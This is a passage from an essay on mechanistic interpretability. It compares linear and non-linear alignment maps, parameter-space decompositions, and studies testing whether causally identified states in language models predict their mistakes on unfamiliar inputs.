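The next test was on Pythia language models, with the task of naming the recipient. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task, but the non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four sizes. The match was perfect when the models had random weights. A model can therefore get a perfect score without being able to do what the algorithm does. This result is worse for unrestricted maps than the theorem alone, because the theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task.

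The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps approached a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. In another experiment, the non-linear maps did badly when the test sentences contained names missing from the maps' training data, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names.

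### Allowing only linear maps

A natural response is to allow only linear maps. A rotation treats every state the same way, so it can't send each unfamiliar combination to whichever state gives the right answer. There is also reason to expect networks to use linear vehicles, since most components begin by taking weighted sums of activations and can easily read a value that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list work that found such directions for arithmetic, sentiment, truth and other properties. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear vehicle in a pretrained large language model.

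This record is weaker than it looks, because the researchers behind it assumed from the start that linear maps would reveal the relevant structure. Researchers have found non-linear vehicles in smaller networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of the activity vector encodes a symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position. If two symbols lie along the same line and differ only in magnitude, no rotation can assign them to separate dimensions.

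Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real structure, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for. In the experiments, the linear maps followed the model's performance quite closely. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linearity but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have supplied some of the computation.

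Restricting the maps to linear ones would not make the realiser unique, even if the restriction were well justified. The 159 mappings in the XOR network used groups of units without recoding them, so the restriction would allow all of them. It would also allow both h3 and the mixture s in the three-unit network.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence that a suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, because the strange maps can also be used, in principle, to control the network. One could read the proof as a method for doing so. To exclude these maps, a philosopher would have to supplement interventionism, for example with a distinction between natural and unnatural parts or a separate theory of what gives a vehicle its content.

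Instead, they rely on their requirement that a deep explanation help predict behaviour on untested inputs. A lookup table doesn't help predict that behaviour, or what the network will do after further training. They suggest that the appropriate class of maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

They argue that the maps they discuss would be hard to find, since even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. But those networks failed only on the algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues found accurate maps for the other algorithms without much trouble, so the reply has to depend on what the maps fail to explain.

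The reply also creates a problem for the constitutive view. If every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, we can't work out which of a network's parts realise a feature just from knowing that it implements a particular algorithm. The choice of map would determine which parts do, and that choice depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Whether a map serves a given aim is still a matter of fact, so the answer isn't subjective. But two researchers with different aims could correctly name different realisers.

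### When two interpretations are equivalent

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing an interpretation by asking whether two models work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so the paper's test, called Congruity, uses a sample. To compare models M and N, the researcher alters components outside each model's circuit, which should produce variants that still work in the same way. She then checks whether a variant of M has activations more like M's than like N's, and does the same for N. Activations count as similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other with little error. If p is the share of comparisons in which a variant is closer to its own model, the score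 is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

The score is 1 when the variants can't be told apart by origin (p is about 0.5) and 0 when each variant is always closer to its own model (p is 1).

The researchers tested this on 600 transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They had built the models from six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorter and a counter scored 0.01. On the task of naming the recipient, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their families but 0.13 across them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

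The test is useful for deciding whether an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one, but the principle behind it doesn't remove the multiplicity in the XOR network. Under that principle, the two XOR algorithms are not equivalent. A network whose units p1 and p2 compute "A but not B" and "B but not A" implements (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). It can't implement an algorithm that needs A OR B at that stage, because p1 and p2 are both 0 whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1, while A OR B is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

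The test also needs a circuit to start from, since the researcher has to know which components she can safely alter. If many circuits pass, the variants will depend on which one she chose. If she allows every possible alignment map, almost any network implements almost any interpretation, so the principle becomes uninformative.

### Looking for the parts in the weights

Another approach is to search for a network's parts in its weights instead of its activations. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for its mechanisms there. They treat all the weights as one long list, θ, and break it into components of the same length:

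θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

One component can contribute to weights in many places. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in several layers, a single component might contain everything the network uses to store that fact. Removing the component should damage answers about the sky's colour without affecting unrelated answers.

Countless sets of lists add up to θ, so Braun and colleagues impose three requirements:

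- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as few layers, and as few independent directions within them, as possible.

They base these on the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. A description of what every neuron does would be perfectly accurate but far too long, and it would mix unrelated functions. Faithfulness to the weights is stricter than faithfulness to behaviour. The three-unit network and its variant give the same outputs but have different weights, so they need different decompositions, as the constitutive view requires.

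To find the components, the researchers start with a rough set and use gradients to estimate which ones matter most on each input. They run the network with only those components and adjust them until its output matches the original's. They also penalise complicated components and any difference between their sum and θ. They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One represented more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread such functions across layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

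It needs a great deal of memory, because every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) addresses this problem with a newer method. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), that method uses much smaller parts and learns to predict which of them matter on an input, instead of selecting a fixed number. Each part is defined by two lists of numbers, V and U. It multiplies the incoming activations by V to get a single number, then multiplies U by that number to produce its output. The single number is a candidate vehicle, and the two lists specify how the network produces it and passes it on.

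Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of the earlier method to a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. If a part is unused on an input, removing any amount of it should make no difference. The earlier method checked this with random removals, while the new one searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

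This requirement also makes it harder to split a mechanism arbitrarily. If the same weights handle all dogs, a researcher can't divide them into a part for poodles and a part for other dogs, because the second part would still affect the output on poodles unless she removed it. Sparse autoencoders often split features this way, which is one reason to doubt that their directions are a network's own units.

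Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with the activation-based methods they compared, and parts that were about as easy to interpret. Many parts of the attention layers spanned several heads. One pair, for instance, detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also edited the weights by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions as intended. These are promising signs that the parts play a role in the model's computation, but a language model has no known mechanisms to check them against. In a footnote, the researchers say one must first accept philosophically that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

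The requirements can also leave a choice when they are met perfectly. In the three-unit network, the weights into the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2·h2 + h3. Here are two ways to split the weights:

(1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0),

(1, 0, 1) = (0, ½, 0) + (1, −½, 1).

In the first split, (0, 0, 1) sends x through h3, and (1, 0, 0) only feeds h1, which has no effect. In the second, (0, ½, 0) sends x through the dormant unit, giving 2·½x = x. The remaining part contributes 2·(−½x) + x = 0, so removing any amount of it does not change the output. In both splits, the parts add up to the real weights, only one part is needed on every input, and each part uses one direction.

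The second split treats h2 as carrying two signals that cancel, much as Wu and colleagues did when they defended the mixture s. Counting the non-zero weights in each part would favour the first split, but it would also treat single units as special, and researchers turned to the weights partly to avoid assuming that units are the right parts.

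## Does knowing the realiser improve predictions about new inputs?

When several candidate realisers pass every test on familiar inputs, testing them on unfamiliar inputs might distinguish between them. Proponents of all three positions can accept this as a fair test, since they all value explanations partly for the predictions they allow.

A small change to the three-unit network shows how the test could work. Suppose h1 equals x up to 10 and then stays at 10, while h3 always equals x. A researcher who has only seen inputs between 0 and 10 can predict the output perfectly from either unit. On an input of 20, h1 is 10, but h3 and the output are both 20, so h3, the unit that affects the output, predicts it better.

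This example favours causal role over co-variation, but it doesn't test constitution. To test that, we need the variant network, in which units a and b each hold x/2 and the output is a + b. If a levels off at 5, the network still returns x for inputs up to 10, but on an input of 20 it returns 5 + 10 = 15. A researcher who knows only that some state carries x to the output will predict 20, while one who also knows that a is part of that state and levels off at 5 will predict 15.

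### Predicting a language model's mistakes

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the states that cause a model's answers also help to predict which answers will be wrong. The experiment is similar to the h1 and h3 example. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was given five tasks: naming the recipient in sentences like the one about the shop, judging whether a price falls within a range (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP).

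They trained their predictors on familiar prompts and then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing dollars with Turkish lira, adding typos or translating the names. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. Rewording the sentences about recipients lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

They compared several ways of predicting whether an answer was right. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own words. Another was an ordinary probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. A "causal probe" was the same kind of classifier, but it read only the states that a rotation search had shown to affect the answer. Their own main method, *counterfactual simulation*, works like this for the recipient task:

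1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of the activations that carries whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and store this part.
3. Patch it into k familiar prompts.
4. Count how often the model now gives the name in the expected position.

The score is the number of expected answers divided by k. If it is high, the new prompt has probably put the model into the state it uses to answer familiar prompts, so the researchers predict a correct answer.

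The table shows AUROC (0.5 for guessing) on familiar inputs and then on changed ones, for one change per task. For confidence, it gives the best score among several versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Causal probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Recipient, new language for names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.914 → 0.806 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
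| RAVEL, new worked examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.895 → 0.917 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.940 → 0.650 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. But besides using causal states, it needs k extra runs of the model and an algorithm for the task, which the other methods don't. The comparison between the two probes is cleaner, because they differ only in which activations they read. Their scores are almost identical on MMLU and UnlearnHP, where the causal state lies at the end of the prompt. On the other three tasks, the causal probe averaged 0.81 over the six changed settings and the ordinary probe averaged 0.70.

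The non-causal predictors sometimes matched or outperformed the causal ones. When the researchers lengthened the UnlearnHP prompts, the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. On reworded recipient sentences, a probe on states that the causal analysis had treated as background scored 0.749, while the causal probe scored 0.665. On MMLU, the causal methods had little or no advantage over confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so the known algorithm leaves out most of what the model does.

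The nearly perfect scores on the recipient task may also be less impressive than they look. The researchers can take the expected position from either the model's answer or the new prompt. If they take it from the prompt, they already know the right answer and could check whether the model gave it.

### The same methods on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried these methods on two models that write programs, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote solutions to programming problems and then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each was correct. The researchers used a rotation search to find six directions that controlled this verdict. They then trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) to predict whether the verdict was right, and tested them on programs in another.

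| Predictor of whether the verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder, same language → new language | gpt-oss, same language → new language |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| Probe on the causal directions | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe on the causal directions beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 in a new language, with a margin of error of 0.021. The probe's smaller input can't explain this advantage, because probes on six random directions scored only between 0.48 and 0.61. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one.

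When Campos and colleagues made a bigger change, training on algorithmic puzzles and testing on practical tasks that use software libraries, all the trained predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. When they trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence reached 0.67 without any training. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself worked.

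The ordinary probes' scores fell by about 0.1 when the language changed. Much of what they had learned seems to have been problem difficulty. A probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations before it had written any code scored 0.891 at predicting whether the program would work, about the same as a probe on its activations while it judged the finished program. The causal directions were similarly limited, mostly helping to identify problems on which the model was a poor judge. Among different solutions to the same problem, all the trained predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts scored about 0.62 in a new language.

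Control over the verdict didn't guarantee useful predictions either. In some layers of gpt-oss, patching the six directions transferred the verdict in over 90% of cases, but probes on those directions predicted mistakes no better than probes on random directions. Huang and colleagues found something similar in early layers of Llama. They suggest that the model easily computes some causally important states whether or not it answers correctly.

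A state that carries "Yes" to the output can explain why the model said "Yes", even if the program is faulty. To predict a mistake, we also need to know whether the model reached its verdict by a method that works for this program. So if a state fails to predict whether the verdict is correct, that is only weak evidence that the state doesn't realise the verdict.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule they suppress

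A state can also predict behaviour on new inputs without producing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The string ")(" is valid only under the counting rule, and the researchers kept such strings for the test.

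All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings but differed in how they treated new ones. Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its attention heads. They looked for heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule, from other positions. Models with heads that made this distinction on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

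The researchers then ablated these patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with heads that always favoured the rule-breaking positions got worse at applying the nesting rule, while models with heads whose preference depended on how the string ended got better at it. The second group's attention patterns had therefore been suppressing the rule they predicted. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result.

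Li and colleagues suggest that such heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. If so, the same training produces both the heads and the behaviour, as with the sailor's barometer and the storm. The heads remain a good sign of the behaviour on new strings because those strings don't break this link. So predicting behaviour correctly on unfamiliar inputs can't by itself show that a state has a causal role, and supporters of the co-variation view can fairly count this result in their favour.

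But the correlation holds across many models, and the researchers could establish it only because they had trained hundreds of them with known behaviour. In a similar experiment on 79 small language models that turn statements into questions, an attention pattern also predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, although ablating that pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may be harder to find in larger models and outside artificial tasks.

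### Editing facts and steering behaviour

Interpretability researchers also hoped that finding a feature's location would tell them where to change it. *Causal tracing* locates a fact by corrupting a prompt and patching in activations from the original run to see which ones restore the model's correct answer. If those activations show where the model stores the fact, editing the weights in the same layer should work best.

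Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the success of an edit was "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing located the fact. Methods such as ROME worked well on feed-forward weights in early and middle layers, even when tracing located the fact elsewhere. The result held across several models, datasets, and methods of localising and editing.

If a ROME edit can work by opening a route the unedited model doesn't use, as Makelov and colleagues found, the mismatch doesn't show that tracing was wrong. The two interventions also differ, since tracing restores activations during one run, while an edit changes the weights for every run.

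*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues to show that a probe can be very accurate even though steering along its direction has no reliable effect. We would expect this if the probe read a unit like h1. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with circuits, where ablating a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts but the finding does not hold when the prompts change.

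Finding a direction that affects behaviour may not be enough to predict what a model will do with new inputs. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which a feature had causal effects on one set of data but might not have them on another. This doesn't refute the causal-role view, because a state can stop playing a role when the inputs change. But a successful intervention on familiar prompts gives limited support to an explanation of what the model will do with others.

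### Mappings that don't carry over

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of vehicle should matter for new inputs. They imagine a child who uses the same/different algorithm on shapes and faces. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do the task with arrows, by comparing them as she compared the faces. If she can't, her internal state represented "the same" only within a limited range of objects.

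The same prediction works for a network only if a pair of matching arrows puts it into the state that the alignment map maps to "same". This could happen if the network has a vehicle that earlier layers set whenever two objects match and that later layers read, because the earlier layers could also set it for the arrows. But if the map is a lookup table like the one used to prove the triviality theorem, it has no entries for the arrows and yields no prediction about them, however well it fits interventions on the old inputs.

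Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues as support, and suggest that the model answered correctly when it matched a new prompt to an algorithm it already had.

That evidence is incomplete because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and didn't compare them with maps foreign to the network. Sutter and colleagues provide closer evidence, since the non-linear maps they trained did badly on sentences with unfamiliar names.

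The argument would also be circular if "native to the system" simply meant "works on new inputs", so researchers need some way to recognise a native vehicle before testing it on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this need may partly justify a preference for linear maps, but they expect some native vehicles to have more complicated shapes. They also think researchers will need to know more about how a network learns.

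Another option is to look for states that don't change when an irrelevant detail of the input does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recommends using such invariances to predict how models will handle unfamiliar data, though it calls detecting failures of generalisation a significant challenge for current methods. A researcher could change dollars to lira and check whether the state that represents "within the range" stays the same, but she would still have to guess which changes will appear in new inputs.

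### When different parts matter on new inputs

The experiments on language models and code compare states that affect the answer with states that may not, so they provide evidence about causal role but not about constitution. The experiments on bracket models come closer to testing constitution because the researchers also checked whether the same parts mattered on familiar and new strings.

Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Of the heads whose preference depended on how a familiar string ended, a quarter consistently favoured rule-breaking positions on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for an ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If they are right, a researcher who knew the backups and their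 limits could predict failures that they couldn't predict from the rule alone. Similarly, knowing that *a* levels off explains why the variant network returns 15.

This result also makes the constitutive view harder to apply. A list of the parts that realise a feature on familiar inputs may be wrong for new ones, even if the network still follows the same rule and the description of the feature's role remains correct.

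Some one-layer models had a different hidden weakness. They classified new strings by the first bracket alone, although they couldn't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, where it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the model has learned to suppress on familiar strings. Such a circuit would resemble the dormant unit h2, which counts as a constituent only if we define the feature as whatever state determines the output. Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires that broader definition.

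The models that followed different rules differed in more than their realisers, because counting and nesting are different algorithms. A direct test of constitution would need networks that run the same algorithm on familiar inputs using different parts. Researchers would then use what they knew about those parts to predict which new inputs each network would fail on.

Even if they succeeded, a defender of the causal-role view could call "unit a levels off at 5" just another causal fact, stated at a lower level.
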